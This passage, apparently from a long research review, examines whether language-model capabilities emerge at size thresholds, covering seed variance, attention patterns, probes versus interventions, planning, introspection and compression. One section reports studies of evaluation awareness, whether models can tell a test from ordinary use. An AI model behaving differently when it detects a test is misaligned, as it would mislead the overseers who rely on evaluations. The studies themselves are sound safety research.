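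Single runs are still normal because repeating them is expensive. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed pretraining, uses one seed per configuration and spends the computing time on tuning hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) instead. Tuning also involves luck. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried random settings on models of several sizes. Only 7.9% of the settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A small model is therefore more likely to do badly just because its developers chose poor settings, which can look like a threshold on a scaling curve.

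### Stable averages

Average benchmark scores usually change little from seed to seed. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for ten runs per size. Only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending, the models averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On 164 programming problems, they averaged 11.9% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

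Allen-Zhu (2025) reports more noise in *Physics of Language Models*, where changing only the seed can move the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters by 2 to 4%. A rise from 1% to 80% is far too large to come from seed variation of this size.

But runs with nearly the same average accuracy often chose different answers. When van der Wal and colleagues compared models that differed only in seed, agreement on individual answers was about halfway between chance and perfect. Scores on a test of one narrow skill could therefore vary much more between seeds than scores on a benchmark that averages over many skills.

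### Two-peaked outcomes

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size. In one task, the models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds per size. In another, they trained on counting from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to extend this to 60, with 250 seeds per size. Both tasks test whether a model has learned a general procedure or only one that works at the lengths it trained on.

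At many model sizes, the scores split into a cluster of runs that mostly failed and a cluster that mostly succeeded, so the shape of a scaling curve depended on the seed. On the counting task, with the same data and hyperparameters, seed 93 gave a curve that stayed low and then rose sharply, while seed 205 gave a steady rise.

A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose that a run either learns a skill and scores 90%, or fails and scores 2%, and that the chance of learning it rises steadily with size. A developer who trains one model per size might get any of the series on the right:

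| Parameters | Share of runs that succeed | Average over many runs | Series A | Series B | Series C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% | 11% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 200 million | 30% | 28% | 2% | 90% | 2% |
| 400 million | 50% | 46% | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| 800 million | 70% | 64% | 90% | 90% | 2% |
| 1.6 billion | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises by about 18 points at every step, with no threshold at any size. Yet 57% of all possible series, weighted by their probability, show one clean jump, as A and B do. Series A would suggest a threshold between 400 and 800 million parameters, and B one between 100 and 200 million. In nearly all the remaining series, the score falls back at some size, as in C, and a researcher might dismiss that as a bad run. Repeated training recovers the second column, but it takes a fair number of runs. If 20% of runs succeed at some size, three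 runs will all fail about half the time, and ten will all fail 11% of the time.

The addition results were similar. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually.

### A threshold below the jump

No run of the smallest addition models could handle the longer sums. The one real discontinuity came when a cluster of successful runs abruptly appeared, at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied depth and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. They call this point the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, which is where a typical single-run curve would jump.

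Minimum capacity also cannot be stated as a number of parameters. The three-layer model has about 9 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables by the usual estimate (12 × layers × width²), while the six-layer model with two heads per layer is much narrower and has about 1.2 million. On the counting task, one-layer models of every width tested scored nearly perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but failed on the longer sequences.

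Luck can also make a capability seem to disappear with scale. As the counting models grew wider at a fixed depth, their average accuracy fell before it rose again. The average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded for a while, even though the successful runs got steadily better.

### Continuous metrics and language tasks

Exact-match scoring can create jumps by itself, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over all test sums, which has no pass mark. The two clusters remained. This measure is still fairly close to exact match, since one bad digit determines the result, but averaging the loss over the whole answer would have hidden that digit.

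Their experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, used an ordinary measure of loss. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this with 80 seeds. With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, nearly every run scored close to zero. With 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above, and with more than 20%, all reached roughly the level of guessing or better. Across the 80 seeds, the distribution of loss on the questions also had more than one peak, while the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak.

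A score near zero is far worse than guessing, so the failed runs were not giving valid answers. The runs differed mainly in whether they learned the answer format, which makes this the closest of these experiments to a test of instruction following. Because all 80 runs started from the same pretrained model, their differences show the role of chance in relearning a skill rather than in acquiring it during pretraining. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the format reliably from the 10% mix, but its larger size may not be the only reason, since it trained for five passes over the data and the smaller model trained for two.

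In a third experiment, larger models varied more between training runs. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the second rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Three-layer models scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were consistent, but which rule they learned depended partly on chance. Most scored 100%, while some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

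### What changes inside a model when a skill appears

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in training when Pythia models learn a capability. The models had 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. In the main task, the prompt contains a sequence ending in 9, followed by the same sequence without its last token, so the correct continuation is 9. They counted the capability as present if 9 was the model's most likely next token at the end of training.

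Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints (saved copies of the model).

To find the cause, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that solved the task with the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each attention head's pattern, the set of weights that determines how much each position draws on each earlier one. Then, in the earlier checkpoint, they forced one head at a time to use its pattern from the later checkpoint and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Inserting the 16 most effective patterns together recovered most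 of the difference, so the earlier checkpoint could now do the task. One of the 16 heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to find the matching place in the first copy, and the task needed both.

The transplant is good evidence that attention was what the earlier checkpoint lacked, because all the other weights came from that checkpoint and evidently sufficed. But the transplant made the capability appear only one checkpoint earlier. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, or about 2 billion tokens, so a change that looks instantaneous could have been gradual. The researchers also chose and tested the heads on the same prompt, so the success in all ten runs is a result about one prompt. When they tried other copying prompts, the most effective heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads. That comparison covered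 only the seven of the ten largest models that could copy every sample.

Baherwani and colleagues saw similar jumps in models' ability to repeat a word from earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, and identify Mary as the recipient in a sentence about Mary and John. As the model learned the last task, the attention of one head moved from "John" to "Mary".

### Why some attention patterns are hard to find

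Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so the researchers built a task for which they knew it. In the linear-map task, the model reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three particular input bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. If an output depends on bits 2, 7 and 11, and these are 1, 0 and 1, that output is 0. The choice of input bits stays fixed throughout training, and the model has to learn it.

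On a parity task, a model that attends to two of the right bits but misses the third can only guess, so its loss barely improves until it has found all three. In a one-layer transformer, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped. At one such drop, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the bits that a single output needed. When the researchers added a bias toward the correct positions in every head, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The hard part was finding the right bits, since computing their parity is simple.

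With 8 input bits, the models could learn any pattern. With 16, patterns that used about half the bits were the hardest, and with 32, the models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except the patterns that used one bit or all of them. The number of possible patterns probably explains much of this. There is only one way to use all 16 bits, but 12,870 ways to choose 8 of 16 and about 600 million ways to choose 16 of 32. Context length also matters when the pattern is simple. In a second task, each cell depended only on its neighbors in the previous row, but with rows of 512 cells, no model made progress until the researchers added the bias.

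Adding heads consistently helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so more heads mean more chances to find it. If each head had a 5% chance of finding a pattern in time, at least one of 8 heads would find it in 34% of runs, and at least one of 32 heads in 81%. That would produce the gradual rise in successful runs that Zhao and colleagues observed. Adding layers did not have the same effect. On the linear-map task, models with 8 or 12 layers did worse than a model with one.

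Some skills appear at a predictable point in training. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that they formed at almost the same point in training across three seeds, and that a formula based on batch size and context length predicted when. This kind of copying is constantly useful for predicting text. Luck probably matters more for skills that are needed less often and that a model barely has the training time or capacity to learn.

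### Skills as discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had already proposed a theory in which sudden learning is the rule. (It has nothing to do with storing weights in fewer bits.) They treat a model's knowledge as a long list of separate units, or quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. Training picks up the most frequently used units first. Suppose the k-th unit on the list is useful with frequency

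p(k) ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

and each unit takes up the same number of parameters. A model with N parameters then learns a number of units proportional to N, and the loss that remains comes from all the units further down the list:

remaining loss ∝ 1 / N^α

So thousands of small jumps add up to a smooth curve. For the Pythia models, α is about 0.083, so a model ten times as large has about 17% less remaining loss. The frequency of the rarest unit a model learns follows the formula Gu's team derived for invented biographies.

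Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this on a network that learned 500 parity tasks of different frequencies. The loss on each task dropped suddenly at a different point, while the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in real language, where some individual tokens became predictable at one particular model size but most improved over several. According to the theory, this is because most predictions draw on many units. They warned that the sharp cases could be noise, because they had only one run per size, and they considered their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns is discrete.

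The repeated runs support the sudden jumps but not a fixed order of learning. In the later experiments, models abruptly learned to continue a numbered list, one of the units Michaud and colleagues identified in Pythia, but at different times with different seeds. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, revised the theory so that the order depends on how often a unit is needed and how hard it is to learn given what the model already has. In their test with 64 parity tasks, more frequent tasks generally came first, and the drop in the average loss was about 23 times as wide as the typical drop for a single task. Their evidence comes from toy problems and a small transformer that writes numbers out in English words.

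### Instruction following and "only above N parameters"

No comparable set of seeds is known for instruction following in large models. The ten 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues come closest in size, but none of their 13 benchmarks tests instruction following, and the models are not public. All ten still scored at about chance on MMLU after 210 billion tokens. A single 13-billion-parameter model improved sharply at around 800 billion tokens, on both accuracy and a continuous measure, but without a second run it is unclear how much that point would vary between runs. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that scores varied "noticeably" when its developers repeated the instruction tuning of 8- and 70-billion-parameter models with different seeds. This shows only the variation from tuning, because the pretraining was unchanged.

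FLAN's threshold for instruction tuning comes from a single series of models. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, since the scores were averaged over many datasets and such averages are fairly stable. But nobody has measured how much the threshold would shift in a second series.

The phrase "appears only above N parameters" can refer to the smallest size at which any training run succeeds or the size at which most runs do, and the two can differ greatly. Training one model at each size usually gives an estimate closer to the second, while claims about what small models cannot do concern the first. Finding the first takes many runs, and even then repeated failure is weak evidence that a model is too small. If a quarter of all runs at some size would learn a skill, ten runs in a row would still all fail about 6% of the time. A more careful claim would give the share of runs that succeeded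 at each size, along with the training data and the shape of the model.

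## Looking inside models of different sizes

Researchers compare activations in models of different sizes to find out whether a small model lacks a mechanism or has it but fails to use it. They have mostly studied three capabilities: choosing words to fit a word that comes later, telling a test from ordinary use, and reporting changes that researchers make to the model's activations. The results depend heavily on whether the researchers only read the activations or also changed them.

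### Reading information and showing that a model uses it

A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations. Researchers often build one by running two types of prompts through the model, such as true and false statements, averaging the activations for each type, and subtracting one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along it. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one type above a random example of the other. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

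A probe's high AUROC does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model needs no plan to produce it.

To show that a model uses information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output. They can set part of the activations to zero, replace them with activations from another prompt (patching) or add a direction to them (steering). If the output changes as predicted, and random changes of the same kind have no such effect, the output depends on what the researchers changed. Removing something gives stronger evidence than adding it, because a large enough addition can change the output through a mechanism that the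 model doesn't normally use.

The two methods can give different results. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. The probe had to choose among four animals, and it did far better than chance on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases. The models may have stored a plan at other tokens, but the information the probe found at the last token had little effect on the story.

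The information that probes can read tends to increase smoothly with size. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using pairs of examples that differed only in the words that decided the label. On true and false statements, the error (1 − AUROC) fell as a power law in the number of parameters N, in billions:

lowest error = A / N^α

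For the seven Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling of size cut the error by about 14%. In the other families the cut ranged from 7% to 24%, and no family showed a threshold.

Too few labeled examples can create an apparent threshold, however. Wu and Wei found that the error with D labels roughly follows

error = lowest error + (0.5 − lowest error) × D₀ / (D + D₀)

where D₀ is the number of labels that takes the probe halfway from guessing to its best result. That number was 8,200 for Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 240 for the 72-billion-parameter model. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.54 for the small model and 0.86 for the large one, so the small model would seem to have almost no information about truth. With a million labels, the measured values were 0.82 and 0.94.

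### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments used interventions to study latent planning, which is planning that a model does not write out. Their definition requires both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model's internal representation of a future word or concept causes it to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. After "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This would be forward planning only, because the next word is "is" whatever the capital.

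The simplest test of both conditions uses a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" instead of "a", the model must already have "accountant" available. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 458 such descriptions, 105 of which required "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately.

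Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. On the "an" cases, the two smallest models always wrote "a", the 4B and 8B models got some right, and the 14B model got more than 80% right.

The smaller models could work out the answer but failed to use it when choosing the earlier word. The clearest evidence comes from a second task, with prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should write "is 1". The smallest models always chose "are". Every model gave the right number when the researchers supplied the correct verb. Given the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog", but the 14B and 32B models did much worse because they tended to change the number to agree with the verb.

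This test shows that a small model has the number by the time it writes it, but not whether it had the number a word earlier. To look for the plan, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express the output of an MLP as a combination of features, each ideally standing for one concept. Only a few of the 163,840 features in each layer are active at once. They classed a feature as a planning feature if it was active just before the article and either raised the probability of the planned word or responded mainly to texts containing it.

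They then set a model's planning features to zero in cases it had got right, which lowered the probability of "an". In cases it had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which raised that probability sharply. Both changes had almost no effect on cases that called for "a", which the models wrote by default. Boosting random features did not help.

A feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" just because the two have similar representations, without any planning. To test this, the researchers boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed. Boosting then had a much weaker effect, and it hurt as often as it helped. The planning features therefore work largely through other features that promote one article or the other, as backward planning requires.

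Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they had a partial form of the mechanism. They had many active planning features when they correctly wrote "an" and far fewer when they failed. The 14B model had many in both cases, and the two smallest models had very few in either. The mechanism is therefore already present, but unreliable, at 4 billion parameters, although the score that depends on it passes 80% only at 14 billion.

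The size needed also depends on the task. On the "is" cases, the 4B model scored just below chance and the 8B model got them all right. In Spanish, where the models chose between the articles "el" and "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few planning features. Training also mattered. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, base models did better than instruct models on "an", but only instruct models learned to write "is" reliably. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training text, since the "is" task involves arithmetic, a focus of instruction tuning. The smaller instruct models were also distilled, which may have affected their results.

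Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn and each kind needs its own mechanism. A model would learn to plan only after exhausting easier ways to reduce its loss, and would learn the most common kinds of planning first. This resembles Gu and colleagues' account of how models allocate limited capacity. It would also explain why the Qwen3 models plan when choosing between "a" and "an" but hardly at all when writing a line of verse.

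### Rhyming couplets

Rhyming requires planning further ahead. Anthropic researchers had found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a line ending in "grab it", it represented "rabbit" before starting the next line and wrote that line to lead up to the word. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines to complete. The 14B model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often.

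To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time. To test backward planning, the researchers took the second line that a model had written under this steering and removed its last word. If the model had written the line to lead up to the new rhyme, the steered model should have found that rhyme more easily from this line than from the original one. It did equally well with both, so the model had not chosen the earlier words to fit the rhyme.

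The models showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active in the 14B model before it wrote "in the". Boosting such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced a whole fitting phrase. But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probes and patching on couplets in three model families. A probe trained at the line break, where a model could store the rhyme before starting the second line, predicted the coming rhyme word better than a probe trained on the next token. This advantage grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was clear only in the largest model.

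They then patched in activations from a first line with a different rhyme, either at the rhyme word or at the line break, and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme:

| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3: 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 1%, 15%, 42%, 53%, 63%, 76% | 7%, 2%, 7%, 2%, 7%, 1% |
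| Llama 3: 1, 3, 8, 70 | 59%, 87%, 79%, 75% | 2%, 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Gemma 3: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 37%, 78%, 90%, 85% | 1%, 0%, 0%, 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the line break. The other models still relied on the rhyme word, even where a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. In Gemma 3 27B, the effect moved from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. Replacing only the outputs of these heads produced the new rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% when replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer.

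This is the closest thing to a sharp threshold in an internal mechanism, since the effect rises from 0% at 12 billion parameters to 67% at 27 billion. But it appears in only one model family. Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as the 27-billion-parameter model and doesn't show the effect, so size alone is not enough to produce it. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and success ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. It also tested only whether the rhyme changed, so it is evidence of forward planning but not of backward planning.

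### Telling a test from ordinary use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model could behave differently when tested. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about how it changes with size, despite using nearly the same method. Both built a probe for every layer by taking the difference between average activations on 203 pairs of prompts. They then tested the probes on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and reported the best layer's result.

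Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that the signal grows as a power law from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The evidence for a power law is thin. Gemma 3 was the only family in the main analysis with more than two sizes, so much of the trend comes from comparing models with different training recipes. The researchers excluded Qwen2.5 from that analysis, citing unusual results and reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. In their appendix, the signal in Qwen2.5 did not increase with size.

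*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes per family, including six of Qwen2.5. Relative depth in the table is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the model to 1 at the end. The last column gives the model's accuracy when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth | Accuracy when asked |
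|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
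| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

In Qwen2.5 the signal rises and falls with no steady trend, in Gemma 2 it weakens with size, and the strongest signal is in a 1-billion-parameter model. With 400 prompts, the sampling error of each AUROC is only around 0.025, too small to explain the decline in Gemma 2. Manek also checked whether the models had memorized the test prompts. Given the first 60% of a prompt's text, the models could not complete it, and they predicted the prompts less well than similar text, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen. These results rule out a power law that holds in every family, but the signal could still rise with size within Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1, which Manek did not test.

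Manek also found that the best layer moves from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones, although Llama 3.2 and the smallest Qwen model don't fit this pattern. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, making it available in earlier layers. A simpler explanation seems to fit Qwen2.5-14B. Its best layer, at a relative depth of 0.021, is the first of 48. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention, so the first layer's activations contain only the individual tokens, without any context. The best probe for this model must therefore have relied on which words the prompts contained, which is information any model receives.

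The models' accuracies when asked are also hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 1B had low accuracy, but it also often failed to follow the instruction to answer in one word, giving a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. Neither study intervened on the activations, so neither shows that a model of any size uses the signal.

A third study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that size matters less than training. The researchers had 37 models judge whether conversations came from a test. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored near chance, and AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, which at that rate is equivalent to making a model 5 to 270 times larger. Much of this ability was sensitivity to format. On prompts where format and purpose varied independently,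 the AUROC of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491.

Interventions show that some models can respond to such a signal, but they don't show that larger models respond more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a readable signal in all six models tested, which ranged from 7 to 49 billion parameters. In the Olmo 3 family, the signal was present in the base models and became stronger with supervised fine-tuning. Yet on individual prompts, the probe's score was barely related to whether the model mentioned being tested. Adding the signal's direction to the model's activations made such mentions more common. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rating rose by up to about 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B but only about 0.2 in the 32B version. The added vectors were up to as large as the average activation, so the result shows that a large intervention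 has an effect, but it is little evidence of what the models do without one.

### Detecting an injected concept

In this research, introspection means that a model accurately reports something about its internal state because of that state, and not by reading its own earlier output. Lindsey (2026) tested for this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The researcher records the activations that a concept such as "bread" produces, subtracts the activations that a neutral prompt produces, and adds the difference to the model's activations while asking the model whether it notices an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. They did better than less capable Claude models, but the results also depended on training after pretraining, and some versions trained not to refuse requests did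 better than the standard ones.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that the yes-or-no question doesn't work in small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, injecting a concept raised the probability of "yes" just as much for questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?" as for the question about an injected thought. The researchers therefore injected the concept into one of several numbered sentences and asked the model which one, since a general bias toward "yes" can't help with that task. They tested Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 4 models of 2, 4 and 26 billion.

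| Model | Best layer and strength, five sentences (chance 20%) | Average over settings, ten sentences (chance 10%) | Same average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 20% or less | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | about 65% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | about 88% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The first column looks like a threshold between 1 and 3 billion parameters. The second looks like a slow rise, because the larger models succeed at a few combinations of layer and strength and fail at most others. The Gemma 4 models show no threshold in the range tested. When they had to choose which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, their best scores were about 85%, 90% and 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same task, all three Llama models averaged below 50% over all settings, so the best scores are weak evidence of how reliable the ability is.

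The last column shows that the 1B model could learn the task. Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned each model on examples in which they had injected a concept into one of ten sentences at a random layer and strength. The 1B model's score rose from the level of guessing to 60.6%, while its MMLU score fell by only 2.4 points. So the small model had enough capacity, but pretraining and ordinary tuning had not given it this skill. Hahami and colleagues also report that the training carried over to comparing strengths, but the 1B model's average on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is only about the level of guessing.

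After fine-tuning, the smallest model scored highest, probably because of the training setup rather than because small models learn introspection better. The training injected concepts at layers 0 to 15, which are all the layers of the 1B model but only the first half of the 8B model. The test covered every third layer of each model, so the larger models had to detect injections at depths they had not trained on.

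Work on larger models confirms that training and prompting can hide or reveal this ability. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning did not fix this, but training on pairs of better and worse responses did. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests from the activations of the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. They also traced detection to features that respond to the injection and suppress other features that promote the answer "no". The base model lacked this mechanism, although it has the same number of parameters.

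A change of prompt can have a similarly large effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into an earlier part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. When asked about the injection, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%. When the prompt included a document on how a model might detect such a change, the probability rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% when there was no injection. The signal was strong in the later layers and faded in the last two or three. The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. Comparing model sizes with a single prompt could therefore place the threshold at almost any size, depending on the model family.

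### Thresholds, gradients and differences between families

These capabilities do not share a critical size, and the pattern depends on what the researchers measured:

| Finding | Pattern with size | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How well a probe can read whether a statement is true | Gradient in all five families | Probe |
| Choosing "an" to fit a later word, in Qwen3 | Gradient in the score from 4B to 14B; partial mechanism from 4B | Intervention |
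| Using the rhyme word, in Qwen3 | Gradient | Intervention |
| Using rhyme information stored at the line break | Threshold between 12B and 27B in Gemma 3; absent in Qwen3 and Llama 3 | Intervention |
| How well a probe can tell a test from ordinary use | Depends on the family | Probe |
| Locating an injected concept | Threshold between 1B and 3B in Llama at the best setting, but a gradient on average; no threshold in Gemma 4 from 2B up | Intervention |

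Only the line-break result supports the strongest claim, that a mechanism exists above a certain size and not below it, and that result comes from one model family. Each size is also represented by a single pretrained model, so another random seed might move the threshold or remove it. Small models that failed at the other tasks often had part of what they needed. Boosting existing features let Qwen3-4B write "an", and a short fine-tuning run let Llama 1B locate an injected concept. A small model may therefore have room for a capability that its answers don't show, and compressing a large model to that size need not remove the capability.

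## Pruning and quantization in increasing doses

To learn which capabilities fail first, researchers compress the same model by increasing amounts, or doses, and test every capability at each dose. Testing at a single dose would only show which capabilities survive that amount of compression. Researchers can then check whether capabilities fail in the same order in other models and with other compression methods.

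### Early results at 4 and 2 bits

The first studies of quantization tested bit widths too far apart to show the order in which capabilities are lost. In *Do Emergent Abilities Exist in Quantized Large Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested learning from examples in the prompt, reasoning step by step and following instructions, all of which many researchers considered emergent. Models with 4-bit weights still had all three capabilities, while 2-bit models did very badly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies* (2024) also reported that 4-bit models performed about as well as the originals on ten benchmarks.

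Wang and Bagci later re-examined the 2-bit scores from the first study and found that every accuracy was at or below chance. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, the 2-bit models scored between 2.3% and 9.0% without examples in the prompt. Scores that low suggest that the models mostly failed to give a valid answer. Adding examples raised a 30-billion-parameter model from 3.7% to 26.1%. This only brought it up to the level of guessing, although it had looked like a recovered ability to learn from the prompt. Because the lighter dose kept nearly every ability and 2-bit quantization destroyed nearly every one, the order in which abilities fail can only be seen at the doses in between.

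### Seven kinds of damage

Wang and Bagci's own study, from November 2026, is the most thorough attempt to find that order. They took eight instruct models from five families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and damaged them in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, silencing random units in the MLPs and removing random layers. The other three were compression methods: Wanda, GPTQ and SparseGPT, a pruning method that adjusts the remaining weights to offset each deletion. The random damage is a baseline. If a compression method removes capabilities in the same order as random damage, the order can't come from the method's rule for choosing weights.

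The same amount of noise may barely affect one model and ruin another, so for each model and most kinds of damage, the researchers first found the doses that lowered the average chance-corrected score to 95%, 85% and so on down to 8%. Layer removal and GPTQ allow only coarser steps. The researchers tested more than 1,100 damaged versions in total.

The researchers tested each version on 16 tasks with 300 questions each. A program generated the questions for six tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities and copying a nonsense word. The other ten tasks came from public benchmarks. Every question appeared in four formats. In the first, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to a few candidate answers. In the others, the model had to write the answer alone, write it inside a JSON object, or write it twice with a comma in between. Comparing results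 across formats separates the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of its format.

### Fragility and strength

Wang and Bagci describe the decline of each task with one formula:

c(d) ≈ exp(−n × h(d))

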